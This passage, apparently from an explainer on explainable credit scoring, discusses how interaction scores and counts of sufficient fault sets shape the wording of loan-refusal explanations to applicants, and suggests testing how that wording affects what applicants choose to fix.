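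A regulator can average equal scores over a million applicants or compare them between two models, but can't do this with sentences. Scores also work better for outputs that change gradually. If each fault raises a predicted risk by an amount that depends on the other, "enough" has no clear meaning until somebody chooses a threshold.

Sentences also get longer as the number of features grows. Suppose an applicant has six faults that each deduct 10 points, and the lender approves anyone with at least 70 points out of 100. Any four of the faults are enough for refusal, so there are 15 sufficient sets of four. "You would need to resolve any three of these six" covers them all, but only because the deductions are equal. With unequal deductions, the lender might have to list several repairs or choose the easiest one. More features also require more runs. Checking every combination of 20 features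 takes more than a million, although a lender could check only the applicant's faults, and four faults need just 16.

A lender could use the interaction score to choose the wording when there are only two faults, since the score is negative in case 1 and positive in case 2. The score can't distinguish case 3 from case 1, because it has the same value in both. To write the third sentence truthfully, the lender needs a record of which checks it made, as it would to calculate a PCI score.

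The wording may matter too, as the urn games suggested. To test this, the lender in case 1 could tell some applicants that "either fault leads to refusal" and others that "approval requires low debt and no default", then ask what they would fix first.
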